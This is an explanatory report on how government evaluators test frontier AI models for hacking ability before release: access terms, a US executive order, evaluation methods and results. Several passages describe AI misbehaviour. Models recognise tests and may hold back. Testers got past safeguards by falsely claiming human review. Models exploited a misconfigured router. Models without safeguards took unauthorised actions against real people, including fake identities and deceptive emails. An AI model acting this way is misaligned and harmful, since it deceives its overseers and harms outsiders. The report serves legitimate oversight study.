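# Verifying government pre-release cyber evaluations of frontier AI models under voluntary access

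## What is a voluntary pre-release cyber evaluation, and what would it mean to verify one?

A pre-release cyber evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can break into computer systems, and it takes place before the developer offers the model to the public or to outside partners. US and UK government bodies run these tests on models from the leading American developers. Access is voluntary, meaning that a developer has no legal duty to hand over a model and may refuse or withdraw. Anyone who wants to rely on a result therefore has to ask how good the test was and how much of the evidence came from the company selling the model.

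A test from November 2026 shows the general pattern. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator of advanced models, access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had not yet released. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. This range, called Zero Energy, imitated a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started on a machine with a standard set of hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login for it. The evaluators told it only to recover the password hash (the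 scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the built-in administrator account in the company's research domain.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, concluded that the newer models could compromise a more secure network without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, is dated 17 November, so the public got the government's finding two weeks after it got the model.

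Zero Energy was a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do without safeguards. Released models come with safeguards that limit what users can obtain, such as refusal training, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and account controls. Testers can also leave these on and try to get round them, which measures how well the safeguards hold. American government evaluators have done this too. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said the government's testers had got past its safety mechanisms with tricks such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses. Such findings do not measure how good the underlying model is at hacking. Zero Energy did measure this, but it did not test the safeguards, and AISI's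 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged. A model can score very high with its safeguards off and be of little use to a criminal with them on, so a summary of either kind of result can mislead if it does not say whether the safeguards were on.

Even a pure capability test measures the model in one set-up. A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting the model's best performance through the scaffold, the prompts, the computing budget or further training. Testers evaluate a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its development, and customers may later use a different version.

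### The evaluators and their agreements

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk, with cybersecurity a high priority. The longer name dates from autumn 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce explains that on 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The agreements predate the change and use the acronym CAISI.

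CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies. Evaluators elsewhere in government give feedback on the tests through this group. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has a separate role under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Its director sets a classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it has no outside check. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

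UK AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the British science department and describes itself on its front page as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. For cyber work it consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending networks. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, AISI's American civilian counterpart, is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. That is one reason a well-documented recent example has to come from AISI.

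The American agreements began as promises in 2023, when several large developers, including Meta and Amazon, agreed to let independent experts check their models for biological and cyber risks. That year the Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. MeriTalk dates the first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that they covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

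The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but kept the testing. It also had the two agreements renegotiated to fit its priorities. A government spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as ongoing, under updated memoranda of understanding. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. Insurance Journal reported that Washington was by then alarmed at the hacking ability of Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

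NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. The announcement mentions evaluations both before and after release, but the count does not separate them or identify which ones tested hacking. The count shows that CAISI has practice, but readers would need a list of the evaluations and their results to know how many models it examined for cyber risk before launch and what it found. NIST also states that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which capability tests need, so there may be cases in which developers did not supply them.

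### Four claims inside one finding

Suppose that a government office announces that it tested a model and found it below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. That sentence contains four separate claims, and each can fail while the other three hold:

- identity: the tested model is the one that the developer released
- elicitation: the test drew out the model's real ability
- measurement: the evaluators measured the score correctly
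- interpretation: the score supports the conclusion

Identity is not trivial to establish, because developers keep adjusting a model until launch, and sometimes after it. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI told the press that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against the riskier kinds of cyber help. The capability finding would still hold if OpenAI had only put a stricter filter around an unchanged model, but it might not if OpenAI had trained the model further. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that the company adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals) had got worse. Identity depends on facts such as whether OpenAI made that adjustment before or after 10 November.

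The evidence that the tested and released models are the same would be a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If testers record the code during the evaluation and someone computes the same code from the model that customers are using, the weights match. Someone other than the developer has to do at least one of the two computations, or the comparison rests entirely on the developer's word. The product can still differ when the weights match, so the evaluators would also need a record of the settings, tools and safeguards around the model, both during the evaluation and in the version customers use.

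The evidence for elicitation is a record of which scaffold the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, how large the budget was, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. The budget alone can decide a result. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved Zero Energy, but its median solve took 42.6 hours. If UK AISI had stopped every run after one day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Help Net Security reports that the institute itself thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could each raise the results further.

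A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the system card. To rule out that a model held back, evaluators would want step-by-step transcripts of what it wrote and did, and probably some way to examine its internal workings.

The count of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is correct, but the task was somewhat easier than the evaluators intended. Measurement looks like Zero Energy's strongest point at first, since a model either produces the right password hash or does not. However, Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the evaluators' admission that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. A fault in the range's router let the models fake connections that seemed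 to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Only the full record of a run can reveal such things. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are tested, told the Associated Press that a check of an agent's final flight booking can show success even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. Evaluators also need evidence that the model had not been exposed to the tasks before. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely circulated ones.

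Sampling error also makes a dozen failed attempts weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model fails 12 out of 12 independent attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any true success rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^12 is at least 0.05, so *p* could be as high as about 22%. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

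Interpreting a score requires a stated threshold and an argument connecting the score to it. Under OpenAI's published threshold, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws for which no fix exists yet) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy bears on the second condition and hardly at all on the first. UK AISI said that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical, and "support" seems the right strength of claim for evidence from one simulated network.

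Peter Haigh of the NCSC also cautioned that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The range had no human defenders, and some of Windows' own protections were off for technical reasons. Readers can weigh the results and these limits because the threshold and test conditions are public, but outsiders cannot do so under the American order, where the threshold is classified.

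Which of the four claims matters most depends on the finding. A finding of dangerous ability depends mostly on measurement and interpretation, because one success is enough to show that a model can do a task under the test conditions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called its Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and poor elicitation could only mean that the model is more capable than they show. A finding that a model is below the threshold depends mostly on elicitation, because a model can fail a task it is able to do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may mean that it lacks the ability, or only that it lacks it with that scaffold and budget, and testers cannot tell which from the score. Identity also matters more for such a finding, since training after the test can add ability that the testers could not have seen.

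### How strongly a claim can be checked

Verifying a claim means checking it with evidence that does not rest only on the word of the party making it. From strongest to weakest, the checker can repeat the test, inspect the records of a test somebody else ran, or accept a report. The details of each check depend on the claim.

| Claim | Repeat the test | Inspect the records | Accept a report |
|---|---|---|---|
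| Identity | Fingerprint the model in public use and compare it with the tested one | Read the developer's training and release logs | The developer states that the two match |
| Elicitation | Run the tasks again with a stronger scaffold or a larger budget | Read transcripts for wasted effort, refusals and signs of holding back | The testers state that they tried hard enough |
| Measurement | Run the same tasks again and score them afresh | Compare transcripts and network settings with the score | The testers publish a success rate |
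| Interpretation | Try other tasks that bear on the same threshold | Read the threshold and the reasoning that leads to the verdict | Officials announce the verdict |

Repeating an evaluation is generally the strongest check, but it can miss a fault in the test environment. A thirteenth run on Zero Energy would have used the same faulty router and very likely had the same outcome, whereas someone reading the network logs could have seen the faked connections. Inspection, however, depends on which records the inspector gets. The NCSC reviewed the design of the range before the test, yet the fault was still there, perhaps because reviewing a design doesn't show whether the router is configured correctly.

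A single finding can mix all three strengths. UK AISI built its own range and ran the models itself, so it did not need OpenAI's scores for the measurement. The definition of "Critical" came from OpenAI, and the press accounts contain only OpenAI's statement on whether the tested version of GPT-6.2 Astra matches the released one. A reader without access to the model or the transcripts relies on the institute's report for all four claims, though the institute does not sell the model.

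It is sometimes reasonable to accept a report, depending largely on what the reporter stands to gain. When OpenAI rates its own model "Critical", it invites restrictions and bad press, which makes the rating easier to believe. A developer's statement that its model falls below the threshold clears the way to a launch, so it would need more support from other sources.

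## What access do government evaluators get, and on what terms?

What an evaluator can verify depends on what the developer provides, for how long and under what restrictions. In the United States, the main published rules for covered frontier models are in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House has not made public the detailed framework under that order, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who took part in the discussions.

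### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The NSA acts for the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, acts for Homeland Security. The departments had to consult several other offices, including NIST, the parent of CAISI.

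The departments first use a classified process to assess models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order gives a developer no right to learn how its own model scored.

The director of the NSA then decides which models cross the threshold. The order requires the director to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. It does not list NIST, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the designation, although the NSA is free to ask for its results.

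Developers cannot opt out of designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says companies can choose only whether to provide access (Breaking Defense, 2026). He reads the order correctly, but the NSA can hardly benchmark a model it cannot run. Before a model goes on sale, the agency needs the developer's help or must rely on the developer's own figures. After that, it can use the model as any customer would. A company that declines to take part can therefore probably delay a well-founded designation until launch.

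Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get early use of the model so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

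The access provision covers up to 30 days before a model's release to partners, which may come well before its public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within its terms. Press accounts often shorten the provision to "30 days before release", which omits both details. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 31 March and sell it to everyone on 30 April. Government access would start on 1 March at the earliest. If the developer let testing continue after the banks got the model, evaluators could have 60 days before the public release, but the banks would have been using the model for the last 30. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases and does not specify whether access continues after the first.

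The 30 days and the accompanying protections apply to covered frontier models, but someone must first test a model to determine whether it is covered. The order does not specify what access a developer gives for that earlier test, or for how long.

The protections are requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (someone with legitimate access stealing or leaking the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. They limit what the government may do with a model and do not entitle evaluators to anything. The order does not define "access" or mention weights, reduced safeguards or records of the model's reasoning, and it leaves open whether evaluators may publish what they find. A developer could comply by offering the same interface its customers will get.

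The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only that section, so agencies keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers on 12 June, ten days after the order. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A developer also could not sue under the order to enforce the clause, because the final section states that the order creates no legally enforceable rights against the government.

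### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers expected the administration to publish the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that it did not plan to. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

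Even those companies may not have the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, says that the White House circulated a draft, companies sent back edits, and the participants were essentially relying on memory afterwards. The terms below are therefore second-hand, and some may be slightly wrong.

The best-supported term is that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to several people briefed on that day's White House meetings, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They added that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The order itself does not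 mention closed models, so the framework is narrower than the order it implements.

The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption matters less for verification after launch, because a government can then download an open-weight model without anyone's permission and run whatever tests it likes. Before launch, the government depends on the developer for access, as it does with a closed model.

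Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a Fortune newsletter. The result is then more likely to apply to the product that customers get. But the government also sees the model late, when the developer has little time to fix anything and may already have been using the model internally for months. Nolan also reports that officials from several bodies will run the review together, with no single agency in charge.

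During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, according to the Axios report of 4 August. Such logs would record who used a model and when, which protects the developer against theft. They could also help an outside checker reconstruct a test later, if the checker were allowed to read them.

Axios also wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan tentatively takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, in which a company uses an unreleased model on its own projects. That would be significant because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the phrase could equally refer to government employees, which would fit the order's requirement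 on insider risk and the storage rules and access logs.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. The reported agreement is weak evidence against Nolan's reading, since a company can hardly run such tests on a model that its staff may not touch, though it could finish them before the review begins. The agreement also means that a model may keep changing around the time of the government's test, which makes it harder to show that the tested and released versions match.

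Axios reported on 9 September that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Participants do not have to disclose the results of a review or even that they took part, according to CBS News. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted Astra. Outsiders rely on statements like his to know whether anyone uses the framework.

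The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the remaining unknowns, including which models it covers and who has access to the text. Official documents since then deal with other subjects. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or evaluation (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). In December the White House announced dates for a separate voluntary accord that six companies had signed. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These auditors may produce useful evidence, but the accord's milestones give government testers no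 new access to models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the staff of CAISI, a civilian evaluator, to report informally to a White House office.

### How deep the access goes

Two governments can both say that they had "access" to a model and mean very different things. The kinds of access can be ranked by how much they let an evaluator find out:

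1. **Queries to the finished product.** The evaluator sends requests and reads answers, as a customer does, and sees only what the safeguards let through.
2. **A version with safeguards reduced or removed.** The evaluator can now measure hacking ability directly, though still with the model as the developer trained it and on the developer's terms.
3. **Internal reasoning and logs.** Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model recognised a test or chose not to try. Logs from the safeguards show why a request got through.
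4. **Fine-tuning.** The evaluator trains the model further, for example on solved hacking exercises. If its score then jumps, the earlier test had understated what the model could do.
5. **Weights.** The evaluator runs the model on its own machines, examines its internal workings and computes its fingerprint. The developer cannot quietly change the model or watch the tests.

The order is rough, because a developer might allow fine-tuning but hide the reasoning, and an evaluator with only the weights would lack the filters and account controls that surround the product. Weights are also the most dangerous thing to hand over, because a thief who copies them has the model permanently. Running a frontier model from its weights takes a lot of hardware and engineers who know the system, which would be hard for an office with CAISI's $10 million a year.

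CAISI has documented access of the first two kinds. Its testers have attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and NIST states that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI's access reaches at least as far. Nolan reports that, besides running the Astra tests in November, it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with internet access and with important cyber classifiers switched off. The two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Incidents like this support using the strict environments that the American framework is said to require, since a model without safeguards is more dangerous to the outside world during the test than it will be afterwards.

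Evidence on the third kind comes from the developers. In September 2025 blog posts, Anthropic said it had given government testers its classifiers' scores in real time, and OpenAI said it had let UK AISI read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. Both cases concerned tests of safeguards, so they do not show that evaluators can read all of a model's reasoning while it attacks a simulated network.

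The NSA's type of access is the hardest of the three to determine. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" could mean that the agency uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government environment, or gets a model to test the security of classified networks. The framework reportedly refers to storing models in high-security environments, which suggests that copies of the weights may be moved, but the destination could be the developer's own data centre.

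| Kind of access | CAISI | NSA | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Documented | Uses Mythos, in an undisclosed configuration | Documented |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | Documented as frequent | Unclear | Documented |
| Internal reasoning and logs | Classifier scores | Unclear | Classifier scores and a safety monitor's reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weights of a closed model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

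"Unclear" means that public statements do not show what access an agency has. An agency may have deeper access than anyone has announced, particularly if the work is classified.

### The NSA as evaluator and user

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased system. Defense One points out that his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was operating.

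The NSA had, however, used at least one model that was not publicly available. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the agency was testing Mythos while Anthropic was holding it back from full release. According to Defense One, current and former officials later told the New York Times that the NSA was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

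That work is partly evaluation and partly preparation for use. An agency that wants a model for its own operations will probably try harder to find out what it can do than a tester who only has to fill in a report. The agency may also have reason to keep a striking result secret. For a developer, the most important term here is the word "use" in the order, because an agency could learn a great deal about a model during a 30-day review and then want to keep using it. How the framework limits continued use is unknown.

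The agency can also lose access, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5 during the export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. This suggests that those parts were not running a copy they fully controlled, although they may instead have stopped using it because of the legal dispute.

### The request to test in America first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The senior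 official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the claim has support from anonymous sources in both governments. None of these accounts reproduces a written request, and the White House and both companies either declined to comment or did not respond in time.

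The request's effect is less clear. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had told a parliamentary committee in a letter earlier in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mint infers that Anthropic was following the American request, but the company's stated reason was that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the episode as part of a pattern, counting two occasions within a month on which Anthropic declined to submit a model.

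OpenAI, at least, kept cooperating with UK AISI, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven weeks after the report. That is compatible with the request, which asked companies to put American testers first but did not ask them to exclude British ones. However, if American evaluators went first and used most of a 30-day window, and the launch date stayed fixed, UK AISI would get only a few days. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, shortly before launch, but nobody has said publicly whether American testing was the reason.

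The framework might turn the request into a standing rule. The order gives the government access before models are released to "other trusted partners", and Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could be one. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order already puts American testing first. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments altogether.

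### What "voluntary" leaves out

In the European Union, access can be mandatory. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, which include serious cyber misuse. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

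CAISI and UK AISI lack legal powers comparable to the European Commission's to back their requests for access. If a developer offers only the finished product, they cannot demand the version without safeguards. European law also requires the Commission to state the purpose and reasons for a request, which the company can then contest. Executive Order 14409 creates no such procedure for developers to contest a designation.

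The European power does not, however, make a government test a condition of release. It exists mainly to check compliance and investigate risks, whereas CAISI and UK AISI seek to measure a model before launch. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the European market, and if the right to demand access begins only at release, it is of little use for a pre-release test. Mythos 5.1, which was offered only to selected American organisations, would probably have fallen outside the Act.

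The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would go further than the order. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA both the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before release, and again after substantial modifications. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would close two gaps in the order, because the review would precede the first release of any kind and evaluators would receive the developer's records along with the model.

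### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it avoids delay. The order's opening section says the administration refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best technology in use quickly. Developers now replace frontier models within months, so a six-month statutory review would often end after customers had stopped using the model. Agencies can also rewrite an agreement far faster than Congress can amend a law, as the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic show.

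Their other argument is that companies cooperate more when access is voluntary, and it is probably the better one for anyone who cares about the quality of the tests. Good elicitation depends on help that is hard to specify in a statute, such as engineers explaining why a scaffold fails, or a version of the model with its refusals removed. A company acting under compulsion may send its lawyers and provide only what the law requires. De Zoete argued along these lines to Parliament when he credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers for its ability to test models that represent large jumps in capability. UK AISI's record gives him some support. It had no legal power to demand anything, but it obtained versions of Astra without safeguards and published a result that was awkward for OpenAI.

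Gottheimer objects that voluntary testing is too weak to replace national security oversight. Mythos 5.1 shows how it can fail, since the evaluator wanted the model and did not get it. Other critics say that the American system is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, saying that the government had asked it to. The broad launch followed in July, after the administration had reportedly approved it. From the other side of politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion, calling the order a de facto licensing regime.

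These examples show pressure over the release of models, but not the government forcing a developer to submit one for testing, and both date from before the framework was finished. Still, companies have probably learned from them that the government may apply pressure. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on firms wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Campus Technology notes that Washington also has leverage through procurement, research funding and export controls.

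The two objections are compatible. Informal pressure may well be enough to make a company submit a model, because officials can easily notice a refusal. It does much less to secure deeper access. Officials need reasoning records or fine-tuning to learn whether the model recognised the test or whether further training would raise its score, and a developer can withhold these while still appearing fully cooperative. Pressure without published rules also gives the company little protection. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would judge a model to be a national security risk and what appeal a developer would have, and the order answers only the first question.

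## How do evaluators measure a model's hacking ability, and what have they found?

Evaluators need tasks they can score without much dispute. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how its methods changed as models improved. The institute first questioned models in a chat, then gave them self-contained hacking exercises, and now also has them attack simulated company networks.

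### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers that the evaluators have hidden in a simulated system. This might require working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, or exploiting a flaw in a website. Software can then check whether the model submitted the right string. Each task also has rules about which methods are allowed, and UK AISI staff read the transcripts to check for cheating before publishing a capability score.

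UK AISI sorts its tasks into four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It allows up to 2.5 million tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) for tasks at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two upper levels. For recent models, it averages the results of five runs. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

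The American and British governments' AI institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. UK AISI's website lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations from that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (published on 19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (published on 18 December). Earlier in 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so evaluators had plenty of harder tasks for measuring improvement. Now they struggle to find tasks that are hard enough. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

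Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised them for being too simple and for rarely including the monitoring a real defender would have. He described how UK AISI began by adapting public challenges and then moved to building its own networks.

### The length of task a model can complete

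A score such as 73% depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) instead measures the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, which is easier to interpret outside the test. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

UK AISI first gives every task in its suite of self-contained exercises a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the others. Then it runs the model on all of them and records the success rates, which tend to fall as the tasks get longer. The usual way to turn these rates into a time horizon, which the research non-profit METR popularised for software tasks, is to fit a curve of this form:

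P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's results. The curve reaches 80% where a − b ln t = ln 4, so the 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b). The 50% horizon is e^(a/b), which is 4^(1/b) times as long. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same reliability.

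UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is just under threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or just under sixfold growth in a year. The later estimate is fairly robust, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

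Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, but this suite can't show how far above. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth as well when UK AISI lifted the token limit. When a model rarely fails, evaluators can't measure how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so they can conclude only that its time horizon is longer than their longest tasks.

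The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps scores low enough for UK AISI to compare models over time. It also makes the time horizon an underestimate, since an attacker can use as many tokens as they like. The time horizon therefore tracks trends reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for declaring a particular new model safe.

### A cyber range from set-up to score

Most of UK AISI's cyber ranges are networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which each weakness leads to the next. The range it has used most in public, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A full attack has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how evaluators score a model on such a network.

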